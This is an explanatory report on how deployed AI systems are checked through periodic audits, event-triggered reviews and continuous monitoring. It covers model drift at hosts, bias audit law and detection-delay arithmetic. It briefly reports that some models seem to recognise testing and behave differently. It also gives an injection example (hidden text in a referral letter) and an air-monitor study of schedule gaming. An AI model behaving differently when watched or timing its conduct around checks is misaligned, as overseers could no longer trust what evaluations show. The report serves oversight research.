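# Continuous Monitoring and Periodic Audits of Deployed AI Systems, and Who Controls the Monitoring Data

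## What do periodic audit and continuous monitoring mean?

An organisation can check a deployed AI system in two broad ways. In a periodic audit, an assessor tests the system against stated criteria on a set date, usually using a sample of its behaviour or records. In continuous monitoring, software measures the system for as long as it runs and raises an alert when a measure leaves its permitted range. Auditing is more familiar because companies have long had their accounts audited. One reason to monitor continuously is that an AI system usually changes after an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites adjustments to the model, changes in the software around it and shifts in how people use it.

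### A hospital and its triage assistant

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI triage assistant. A nurse types in a new patient's symptoms and readings, and the assistant suggests how urgently a doctor should see that patient.

Several organisations are involved in producing or overseeing the suggestion. The developer trained the model, the part of the assistant that computes an answer from the nurse's text. The host, here a cloud company, runs the model on its servers and responds to requests. Some companies both develop and host models. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and the nurse is the user. An auditor assesses the assistant against a set of criteria and may work for the hospital, the developer or neither. A regulator sets rules that the others must follow and can ask for evidence that they did.

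No one in this arrangement has all the information. The cloud company can see the requests and answers, but it does not learn that a patient the assistant marked as able to wait collapsed an hour later. The hospital knows about the collapse but may not know that the host switched to a new version of the model the night before.

It also matters whether a check covers the model alone or the whole system around it. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for turning test results into deployment decisions, uses the term "configured system" for a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and working context. The hospital's configured system includes its own instructions to the assistant and its own rule about when a nurse may overrule it, so the developer's test scores for the model, even if good, do not show whether the hospital's system is safe. Srivastava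 is the paper's only author and says that nobody has yet validated the method, but the distinction between a model and a configured system does not depend on whether the method works.

### What starts a check

The hospital might hold its periodic audit every March. The auditor samples a few hundred of the assistant's suggestions from the past year, asks senior doctors to judge the same cases without seeing those suggestions, and reports how often the doctors and the assistant agree.

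An event-triggered review covers similar questions but starts in response to an event, such as the host announcing a new model version or a patient being harmed. There may be two in one month and then none for a year.

Continuous monitoring checks a system while it is in use. For example, software might track the share of patients the assistant marks as urgent. If that share is normally between 18 and 24 per cent and drops to 9 per cent one morning, the software alerts someone.

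Brundage and colleagues want a mature system of oversight to use all of these methods. Deep periodic assessments would cover what changes slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture. New releases and serious incidents would trigger reviews. Automated monitoring would cover what changes quickly, such as the behaviour of the interface customers use to send requests, and unnoticed changes to settings.

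Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, defines a monitoring system as one that identifies and flags output that does not meet expectations, and she insists that those expectations come from people outside the system. In her medical example, a developer may train a treatment-recommendation system on data from several hospitals to get the best general performance, but the system may still have to adjust to the protocols of the hospital that uses it. Somebody has to write those protocols in a form that software can apply, just as somebody had to choose 18 and 24 per cent in the triage case.

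Onnes also distinguishes this from ordinary anomaly detection, which compares new cases with a statistical picture of normal ones. Unusual output may be correct, as when a bad flu week changes the share of urgent patients. It is worse when an assistant marks the right number of patients as urgent but picks the wrong ones, because its output stays inside the range and triggers no alert.

So an alert is a reason to look, but it does not yet establish a fault. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), a set of requirements for auditing whether systems keep behaving reliably, calls for people to check automated alerts before treating them as evidence of decline. It also calls for the audit to state what the organisation monitors, how often, and which changes should prompt further investigation. In practice, then, the monitor will be a common trigger for event-triggered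 reviews.

### Neighbouring practices: logging and testing before release

Logging means keeping records. If the hospital stored every suggestion for ten years and never looked at one, it would be logging but not monitoring. If it ran a simple counter that raised alerts but stored nothing, nobody could find out which patients an alert concerned. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* makes logging a separate requirement because auditors need the records to reconstruct a problem after the event. Since an auditor can sample only records that somebody kept, logs matter as much to the March audit as to the monitor.

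Pre-deployment evaluation means testing before release. The most detailed official account of how it differs from monitoring is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4. The report describes this testing as valuable but limited, because it mostly takes place in controlled settings. No test set contains the variety of situations that real users bring. The same input can also produce different outputs, so a single test is less informative than it would be for conventional software. Some models have also shown signs of recognising when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

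Pre-deployment evaluation of the triage assistant might mean running it on 2,000 old cases before any nurse uses it. The March audit can use the same method on cases from the ward. Unlike the old cases, these include the hospital's own patients, its way of writing notes, and whatever has changed since launch.

### Cadence, coverage and independence

A check can be frequent, thorough or trustworthy without being the other two, but people often use "continuous" as if it meant all three.

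Cadence is how often a check takes place. Coverage is the share of the system's activity that the check examines. Say the emergency department sees 200 patients a day, or 73,000 a year. If a doctor reviews one randomly chosen suggestion every day, she reviews 365 a year, or 0.5% of the total. An auditor who comes once a year and reviews 365 suggestions from the past year achieves the same coverage. The daily check may well find a new fault sooner, but it leaves 199 of each day's 200 suggestions unreviewed. A yearly check could also have full coverage if software reviewed all 73,000 stored suggestions.

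Independence concerns who does the checking and how free they are of the organisation being checked. If the cloud company screens every request and answer as it passes, cadence and coverage could hardly be higher, but the company is still judging its own service against limits it chose, and it decides whom to tell. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing, which covers the most capable models and the companies that make them, as work done by third parties with deep access to non-public information. They argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries.

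Other writers use "audit" more loosely. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes continuous auditing by a developer's own staff. The paper points to real benefits. Problems surface as they arise instead of months later, and automated pipelines supply the evidence, so auditors need not keep asking engineers for logs and walkthroughs. It keeps annual audits as the professional baseline for high-risk areas. Continuous auditing of this kind makes checks more frequent, and perhaps broader, but the company still carries them out itself.

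Hiring an outside auditor does not guarantee independence either. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and at the lower levels the auditor relies more heavily on information that the company provides. An auditor with no ties to the hospital or the host still depends on the host if the host selected the cases to be reviewed. Srivastava's method addresses the same concern by grading the independence of the evidence and how well a safeguard has been shown to work on separate four-step scales, so that a good grade on one cannot make up for a poor grade on the other.

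### From billing systems to AI

Continuous auditing began in accounting, three decades before it was used for AI. Auditors traditionally worked in cycles, examining transactions after the business had completed them. Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, trace continuous auditing to a 1989 paper by Groomer and Murthy, and to a 1991 paper in which Vasarhelyi and Halper added a monitoring layer for auditors. A Bell Labs paper, *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989), described a method for auditing large database systems and contrasted it with the traditional approach.

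Vasarhelyi (1996), in *CPAS/CCM experiences*, later explained how the system worked. It sent copies of key management reports over a network to a separate audit workstation, extracted the figures and compared them with set standards. For a billing system, the figures included the number of bills due, the number held back because of serious data errors, and the total amount billed. The software then tested whether the figures were consistent with each other. The amount billed should equal the value of invoices received, less those that failed a check, adjusted for any change in the value of invoices held back.

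A breach raised an alarm. Less serious operational alarms went to the managers running the system. More serious ones went to the auditor and could start an "exception audit", and the most serious also went to top management. Tests that an auditor would normally run once a year could run every day, and the auditor would step in only when something looked wrong.

The early system shows that the word "continuous" doesn't specify how often checks happen, how thorough they are, or who does them. Vasarhelyi glosses it as "continuously (i.e., daily)". The system checked totals that included every bill, but it didn't examine individual bills, so a bill for the right amount that went to the wrong customer would leave the totals in balance. The project grew out of the concerns of an internal audit department, so the company was examining itself.

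Vasarhelyi distinguished measurement, which takes figures from reports the system already produces, from real-time monitoring, which checks a process as it runs and can interrupt it. The prototype used measurement. In the emergency department, a midnight report on the day's suggestions would help the next day's patients, but a real-time check might help patients the same day by holding back a suggestion before the nurse reads it.

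Minkkinen and colleagues applied the idea to AI. They describe ordinary audits as snapshots and worry that a system that complies with the rules on the day of the audit may not comply later. They define continuous auditing of AI as a "(nearly) real-time electronic support system for auditors" that automatically and continuously assesses an AI system's consistency with relevant norms and standards. They deliberately left "principles" out of the definition because no one can continuously check a principle such as fairness until someone turns it into a specific standard. This is close to Onnes's point about expectations.

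Their argument applies most directly to systems that keep learning in use, and they concede that many AI systems run on fairly static models with occasional updates. The argument still has some force for these systems. Even if the triage assistant never learns from a patient, its behaviour can change overnight when the host replaces the model or the hospital rewrites its instructions.

The accounting tradition and the AI proposal differ on whether continuous auditors should be independent. A 1999 definition from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, quoted by Minkkinen and colleagues, describes continuous auditing as a way for independent auditors to give written assurance during or soon after the events concerned. Minkkinen and colleagues think the AI version suits internal audit departments better, at least for now, because it requires constant access to the system, which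 outsiders seldom have. They also scored existing AI auditing tools and frameworks against six criteria from the accounting literature, such as automatic operation and predetermined criteria, and found few that were directly suitable.

### NIST's definition and its six categories

Four years later, NIST tried to clarify the vocabulary. Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement, "potentially 'continuous,'" including tracking, evaluation, data collection and information gathering. The post-deployment period begins once a system is at least partly operational. Their definition covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, so it excludes measures such as how widely a country has adopted AI.

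This is a much wider definition than that of continuous monitoring above. A yearly survey of the nurses would count, and so, it seems, would the March audit. A hospital that reports that it "monitors" its assistant in NIST's sense has said nothing about cadence. (Participants in NIST's own workshops asked what the difference between monitoring and an audit was.)

The report sorts monitoring into six categories by what it measures. The questions in the last column apply them to the triage assistant.

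| Category | What it measures | A question for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Do the suggestions still match the judgement of senior doctors? |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Do answers arrive promptly on a crowded Saturday night? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Do nurses weigh the suggestion or simply accept it? |
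| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Can text hidden in a referral letter change the urgency rating? |
| Compliance | Whether the system adheres to laws, standards and guidelines | Does the assistant read only the records it may lawfully read? |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide downstream effects | Do some groups of patients wait longer wherever hospitals use this product? |

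Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. The list is useful mainly as a reminder that "we monitor it" may refer to only one kind of monitoring. A host's dashboard of response times and error rates belongs to the operational row, and it can show no problems all year while the assistant sends patients who are having heart attacks to the waiting room.

The report's central finding is that people in the field agree that monitoring is needed after release, but best practices, validated methods and common terminology remain "nascent". Most of the report describes the technical and organisational obstacles. The finding is based on three workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025 and on 87 papers, none later than June 2025. Two reviewers sorted material from the workshops and papers into themes, and NIST did not test any monitoring tool. The report is therefore good evidence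 of what practitioners felt they lacked in mid-2025, but weaker evidence of how well any particular method works or of what has appeared since.

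## How soon does an audit stop describing the system in use?

Suppose the March audit finds that the hospital's triage assistant agrees with senior doctors in 94 per cent of cases. If the host changes the model in April, the 94 per cent describes a model no longer in use, and nothing in the hospital's report shows this. The basic argument for continuous checks is that other people can change a system after an audit without telling the auditor.

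Companies that build on conventional software can test a numbered version and keep using it until they are ready to move to the next one. With hosted language models, however, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that the host can update a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its safety policies or the machines it runs on while customers keep sending requests to the same address. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) adds other possible changes, such as compressing the model or rewriting the standing instructions it receives before each request.

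### An audit repeated after a year

The most direct evidence on how long an audit result lasts comes from a repeated audit. In the preprint *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) set up an investment tool like one a venture capital fund might use. A language model received a short startup pitch and a profile of the founder, then returned a decision on whether to invest and an amount in euros.

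The pitch, for a language-learning app, stayed the same while the founder varied. Each founder had one of 36 names, which signalled their gender and one of six origins, and had attended one of six universities. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). This made 216 founders. Each model judged every founder 25 times, so one run took 5,400 calls.

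Facchini first ran the audit in September 2025 on four models, from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. The second round, a year later, covered the one original model still available in the same way, the successors to all four, and a model from Anthropic. Five weeks later, in October 2026, six models judged the original pitch and five new pitches from other industries. The three rounds totaled 248,400 calls over 13 months.

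The main measure was the elite premium, the extra money a model gave to founders from the elite universities. Facchini does not claim that this premium is unfair, since an elite degree may have some economic value. The study needed an effect that all the models shared and that was large enough to stand out from random variation.

By the second round, three of the original four models had been withdrawn. On 14 May 2026, Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's model, removed it from the pay-per-call service that Facchini had used. Mistral retired its model on 31 May, and Google shut its own down the next day. Only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name, and in October OpenAI announced that it would shut that model down in January 2027. These retirements are the study's best-supported finding because they are on public record and don't depend on statistics.

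### The model that kept its name

The date in "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" marks it as a snapshot, a version meant to stay fixed. Facchini sent it identical prompts in both years, but the elite premium fell from €16,950 to €12,966. Cohen's *d* for that premium, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the spread of the amounts, fell from 0.47 to 0.37. By the same measure, a premium for founders with French names over those with White American names fell from 0.30 to zero.

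Facchini tested nine such effects together and found that the overall pattern differed between the two years. If nothing had changed, a difference that large would occur about once in 200 tries. The evidence for any single change is weaker. Each run produced 5,400 answers but used only 36 names, and answers about the same name tend to be similar. The fall in the elite premium is statistically significant if every answer counts as separate evidence. On a stricter test that accounts for the small number of names, neither that fall nor any other single change remains significant after correcting for testing nine effects at once.

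A further test ruled out a change in the elite premium as large as 0.20. A fund that relied on the 2025 figure for this model would therefore have correctly expected a premium but somewhat misjudged its size. When Facchini repeated the run five weeks later, the premium had risen only from 0.37 to 0.38.

### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways a host can make an audit out of date. In version drift, the host keeps the same model but serves it differently, for instance with new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the host replaces or removes the model.

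On 1 July 2026, Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model with a new safety filter and unchanged weights, which is an example of version drift. On 8 October 2026, Google disclosed that it was sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, which is an example of product drift. Customers who had changed nothing began to get answers from a different model.

Product drift is easier to notice than version drift because hosts usually publish the date of a retirement or redirect, even if only on a web page the auditor has to know about. Version drift often has no public date. OpenAI states in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but Facchini found no record of whether that happened to gpt-4.1 between the two rounds.

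Facchini interprets the shift in gpt-4.1 as version drift but can't prove it, because the answers alone would look the same if OpenAI had quietly swapped the model. The 2025 run did not save the model name that the server returned with each answer, and no billing record for gpt-4.1 survives from that month, so the only evidence of which model answered is the code that sent the requests.

### What the successors inherited

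The elite premium was positive in all sixteen runs of the original pitch, across five developers. It also held in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch in the October round, and all three exceptions came from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. Facchini concludes that the whole class of models shares the bias, perhaps because they learned from similar data, but that the audit evidence applies only to the model tested and stops being current when that model is retired.

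The successors showed the bias in different ways. DeepSeek's original model funded 59 per cent of founders, and its funding rate was 7 percentage points higher for elite founders than for the rest. Its successor funded 74 per cent, with a gap of 33 points. Among funded founders, the elite investment advantage shrank from about €30,400 to €9,400. An auditor who had learned in 2025 to look at investment size would have reported an improvement, although the overall premium had more than doubled.

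Mistral's successor model showed a slightly smaller premium in euros, but Cohen's *d* rose from 0.23 to 0.51 because the new model's amounts varied much less. Only the OpenAI pair ran on the same day, and its difference in the elite premium was not statistically significant after correction. In the other three pairs, the successor ran a year after the original, so the comparison mixes the effect of a new model with anything else that changed in that time.

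The claim about a whole class of models also needs some care, since Facchini chose the elite premium partly because it was likely to appear everywhere. Its persistence is therefore weak evidence about biases in general. A smaller premium for women also appeared in all sixteen runs, but the premium for French names disappeared from one model within a year. Some biases may well be specific to one model and disappear with it.

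Even so, an old audit keeps some value. From the 2025 results, a fund could have correctly predicted that any replacement model was likely to favour elite founders, and that the next audit should test for this. It could not have predicted how large the effect would be or whether it would appear in the decision or the amount. This is a good argument for event-triggered reviews that use earlier audits to decide what to test. Facchini recommends that organisations audit again after a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the model's technical fingerprint, and that auditors test a property across a developer's successive models instead of just one.

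A fixed calendar could easily miss such changes. The premium in Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, under an unchanged name, and that rise passed the strict test. But Facchini reran each model only once and can't say whether this was a real change or ordinary variation between runs. This uncertainty also affects the main result, because a fall of 0.10 over a year is less impressive if a model can vary by 0.17 in five weeks.

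All of this comes from one author and one decision task. Facchini developed the theory after seeing the data from the first two rounds, and nobody checked whether people would read the 36 names as intended. Facchini also discloses that an AI model drafted substantial parts of the text. The theory covers only systems that a third party can change. It would not apply if a hospital downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may copy, and ran it on its own servers, because the hospital would decide when the model changed.

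### How much notice hosts give

Re-audits can follow changes only if deployers hear about the changes in time. In October 2026, Facchini examined the public documents and terms of six companies and compared the notice they promise with the notice they gave for models in the study.

| Host | Notice promised for standard models | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months, for gpt-4.1 |
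| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months, for mistral-large-2411 |
| Google | None stated | About 3.5 months, for gemini-2.0-flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date found, for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet, for claude-fable-5-1 |

Both companies that promised six months' notice gave three. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. The promised periods are all shorter than a year, so a deployer with a new audit can't count on the model staying available until the next audit.

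The promises are also fairly weak. They appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time, and Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. Only Anthropic promises without restriction that a fixed version will stay the same, but its promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. These findings rest on one person's coding of the documents, with help from a language model, and large customers may have negotiated better terms in private.

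### Other evidence that hosted models change

The best-known early evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions, and both models made more formatting mistakes in code.

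These were two openly different versions, so the comparison shows that an update can make a model worse at a task, not that a supposedly fixed version changes. A later test comes closer to showing such a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Both tests used the same model name, which the host can point at updated versions.

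Outsiders find small changes to a system hard to detect from its answers alone. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a method that uses eight questions to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95 per cent accuracy. But it also cites work by Cai and colleagues, who concluded that software-only tests are unreliable when the replacement model differs only subtly from the original.

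*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect very small changes in a hosted model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some hosts return the highest of these probabilities along with the answer. The researchers sent the single letter "x" once an hour, asked for one token back and recorded the probabilities. Because the probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, the software compared one window of 24 readings with the next and reported a change only when the difference was far outside the normal range. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs about 14 cents a year for each endpoint (the address at which a host serves a model). The two older methods they compared it with would cost $146 and $332.

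Researchers tracked 189 endpoints at ten hosts for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, where customers might expect more stability because the published weights are fixed. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 58 per cent chance of changing at least once between yearly audits.

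Rates varied widely around that average. Fireworks had 2.2 changes a year, while OpenAI's own 19 endpoints showed none. One OpenAI model, gpt-4o, did show a change when Microsoft's Azure hosted it, so a developer's record may not hold when another company hosts its models. The lack of changes at OpenAI's own endpoints is some reason to be cautious about Facchini's reading of gpt-4.1 as version drift, though the two studies overlap by only a few months.

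No host confirmed any of the changes. Nebius and Lambda would not share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method also can't show whether a change matters. One of the 37 changes was probably a superficial one to how the model splits up text. The method works only where hosts return probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints did. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using the method to trigger deeper investigations.

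### New York City's yearly bias audit

Some laws nevertheless rely on a yearly audit. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, covers software that employers use to help decide whom to hire or promote. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that employers may use this software only if the software has had a bias audit within the past year. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the world's first to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

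An independent auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the tool selects people from one race or gender category by the rate for the category with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The city's rules require historical data from the tool's actual use, so the data predates the audit. If the auditor uses the past twelve months of records and the employer relies on the result for another twelve, the oldest records will be two years old by the end.

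Facchini's figures show how such a ratio could change. The law doesn't cover education, but the same calculation works for elite and other founders. The ratio is about 0.89 for DeepSeek's original model and about 0.63 for its successor. A rule based only on the time since the last audit would let an organisation rely on the 0.89 until the year was up. Because gpt-4.1 funded every founder, its ratio was exactly 1 in both years and would not have shown the premium at all. More frequent audits would not have shown it either, since the problem there is the choice of measure. These comparisons matter more for hiring tools that run on hosted models than for tools whose model the employer controls.

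New York's bigger problem so far has been that many audits may not happen at all. Employers decide whether the law covers them, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only nineteen audits appeared in the first six months. Employers also don't have to act on a bad result, according to city guidance cited in the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

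DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller published an audit in December 2025 calling the city's enforcement of the law, Local Law 144, "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT services firm, gives the Comptroller's figures. Among 32 companies, the city had found one problem and the state's auditors found at least 17. The city department that enforces the law had received two complaints in two years.

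*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale was telling clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026). Stricter enforcement would probably produce more audits, but each would still describe the tool as it was when the audit's data was collected.

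### Illinois and annual audits from 2028

Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of safety practices at the developers of the most powerful AI models when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

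Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines whether the company has met its duties, such as publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and assesses its internal controls. The Act does not require the auditor to test how a model behaves in use, so the result should stay accurate for longer than a bias score. Company procedures usually change less often than models do, which is why Brundage and colleagues would rely on periodic assessments for governance.

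For the models themselves, the Act's reporting requirements depend more on events than on the calendar. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

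However, each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A new safety filter or an infrastructure change might not qualify, so the developer would not have to publish a new report, even if the model's answers had changed.

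## How much more is found by checking more often or checking everything?

Suppose the host replaces the model behind the hospital's triage assistant, and the new version has a fault that nobody notices. The detection delay, the time from the fault's start to its discovery, depends on when the next check comes and how likely that check is to find the fault.

### How long a fault waits for an audit

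Say audits come every T months and a fault is equally likely to start on any day between two of them. The wait for the next audit then averages T/2. That audit finds the fault with probability p. If it misses, the fault runs for another T months, and the following audit again has probability p of finding it. On average it takes 1/p audits to find the fault, so after the first wait there are 1/p − 1 further waits of T months each:

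Expected delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

If each audit has an even chance of finding the fault (p = 0.5), the expected delay is 18 months with yearly audits (T = 12) and 1.5 months with monthly audits. At 200 patients a day, the assistant would assess about 110,000 patients during the longer delay and about 9,000 during the shorter one. Some faults last much longer than the average. With yearly audits, one in eight would be missed by three audits in a row, and would have been running for at least two years by the third audit.

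The formula also shows that more frequent checks can make up for less thorough ones. A yearly audit that always finds the fault (p = 1) has an expected delay of six months. A monthly check has the same expected delay with only about a 15 per cent chance of finding the fault each time.

These results assume that the fault starts at a random time, but in practice faults often start when somebody changes the system. If the host always updates the model just after the yearly audit, the first wait is a full 12 months and the expected delay rises from 18 months to 24. The hospital can shorten the delay by holding an event-triggered review on the day of each update. If that review has the same even chance of finding the fault, it finds half of the faults at once. When updates come at random times, the other half still take 18 months on average, so the overall average falls to nine months. Auditing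 every six months would have the same effect, but the review works only if the hospital hears about the update.

The audits also have to be independent, meaning that a miss this month doesn't make a miss next month more likely. Repeating the same test breaks this assumption. Suppose p is 0.5 because the test always catches half of all faults and can never catch the rest. Monthly audits would then find the first half after about two weeks on average and never find the others. In Facchini's results for gpt-4.1, for example, a check of funding rates could never have shown the elite premium.

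### What a sample misses

The value of p depends partly on how many cases the auditor examines. If a failure occurs in a share r of cases, a randomly chosen case is free of it with probability 1 − r, and all n cases in a random sample are free of it with probability (1 − r)^n. The sample therefore contains at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − r)^n.

| How often the failure occurs | Chance that 1,000 cases include one | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
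|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | About 300,000 |

As a rule of thumb, a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure requires a sample size of three divided by the failure rate. The doctor reviewing the sample still has to recognise the failure.

The two formulas can be combined. If an auditor examines 1,000 cases once a year and the failure occurs in 1 of 100,000, p is about 0.01 and the expected delay is about 100 years. Examining 1,000 cases every month shortens the delay to a little over eight years, but examining 12,000 cases once a year would shorten it by almost the same amount. For rare failures, the delay depends mainly on the total number of cases examined, and spreading them over more dates barely shortens it.

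Checking more often helps most with common failures, whereas checking more cases helps most with rare ones. If 1 case in 100 goes wrong, examining 360 cases once a year gives an expected delay of 6.3 months, while examining 30 a month gives 3.3 months. The yearly sample is almost certain to contain a failure, so most of its delay is the wait for the annual check.

Even a deployer that checks every case may handle too few to find rare failures. The hospital's assistant handles 73,000 cases a year, so a 1-in-100,000 failure would happen about once every 16 months. If the hospital reviewed every suggestion for a year, it would have a roughly even chance of seeing no such failure. A host that handles a million similar cases a day for many hospitals would have about ten such failures to find each day.

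A targeted sample can find failures with far fewer cases than a random one. Suppose all the failures occur among the 1 per cent of patients who take a certain drug, at a rate of 1 in 1,000 within that group. A sample of 3,000 cases from the group would have a 95 per cent chance of including a failure, while a random sample of all patients would need 300,000 cases for the same chance. But the auditor would need some reason to suspect that drug.

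### The false alarms that come with full coverage

Software can check every case, but it makes mistakes. The host with a million cases and ten failures a day uses a monitor with 90 per cent sensitivity, so the monitor flags nine of the ten failures. It also has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the share of harmless cases that it flags. Because nearly all of the million cases are harmless, the monitor raises about 1,000 false flags a day, and fewer than one flag in 100 is true.

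One remedy is to run a second, slower check on only the flagged cases. If it also has 90 per cent sensitivity, and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it keeps about eight of the nine true flags and ten of the 1,000 false ones.

| Check | True flags a day | False flags a day | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Second check added, with independent errors | 8 | 10 | About 45% |
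| Second check added, repeating half of the first check's false alarms | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

The middle row applies only if the two checks make unrelated errors. If both use similar models, they may both flag the same odd but harmless phrasing. In the last row, the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, so it removes much less of the work. Adding the second check also means that two of the ten failures are missed instead of one.

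A noisy monitor is still useful, because the host can learn that a fault exists without finding every failure. One in 100,000 cases is a failure, compared with about 1 in 112 of the cases the first check flags. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen flags a day has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing at least one true failure that day. If she chose the 100 cases from all the traffic instead, she would have a 0.1 per cent chance. Someone has to read the flags, because nine extra flags would not be noticeable in a daily total that varies by about 30 by chance.

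The 90 per cent sensitivity applies only to failures the monitor's designers anticipated. For other kinds of failure, sensitivity could be close to zero, in which case checking all million cases would find almost none of them.

### Air monitors on a published calendar

Evidence from air pollution suggests that organisations often behave differently when an audit is due. The calculations so far do not account for this.

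Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitors on the ground to decide whether counties meet national limits on particulate matter (tiny particles in the air). To save money, it allowed many sites to take a reading only every sixth day. It published each year's calendar in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) examined pollution on the other five days.

Zou needed a second measure of pollution that didn't depend on the six-day monitoring schedule. A NASA satellite passed over every site at about 10:30 each morning and recorded how much the particles in the air dimmed the sunlight. He compared the satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 across the six-day cycle at 1,193 sites in 563 counties.

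Pollution was about the same on all five unmonitored days and dropped on the sixth, when it was monitored. On average, it was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, which is similar to the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7 per cent when the county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, but there was no detectable gap when they had been far below it.

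Several comparisons support Zou's view that the calendar caused the gap. He found no gap at sites with daily monitoring. He also found none around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 sites where the EPA's monitor was retired, the gap closed afterwards.

At the retired sites, pollution rose on days that would have been monitored and hardly changed on other days. The counties' earlier pattern therefore seems to have come from real cuts on monitored days, with little sign that polluters had shifted emissions to other days. The official readings were accurate for the days they covered but made the air look cleaner overall than it was.

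Zou also found signs that local governments took part. When they expect bad air, these governments issue public warnings and ask people to drive less and save energy, with some discretion over the timing. The warnings were 10 per cent more likely to start on a monitored day. The effect accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, but it is hard to explain unless some officials took the monitoring schedule into account.

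An industry's ability to adjust quickly also mattered. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which run at roughly 60 per cent of capacity and can probably move work from one day to another. Coal power plants often run around the clock, so cutting output for a day would be expensive.

More frequent monitoring seemed to help. At sites that took a reading every third day, the gap was below 0.3 per cent and not statistically significant. Zou warns that such a schedule can still be gamed, because he found a gap at those sites where no daily monitor was nearby.

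### When China automated its air monitors

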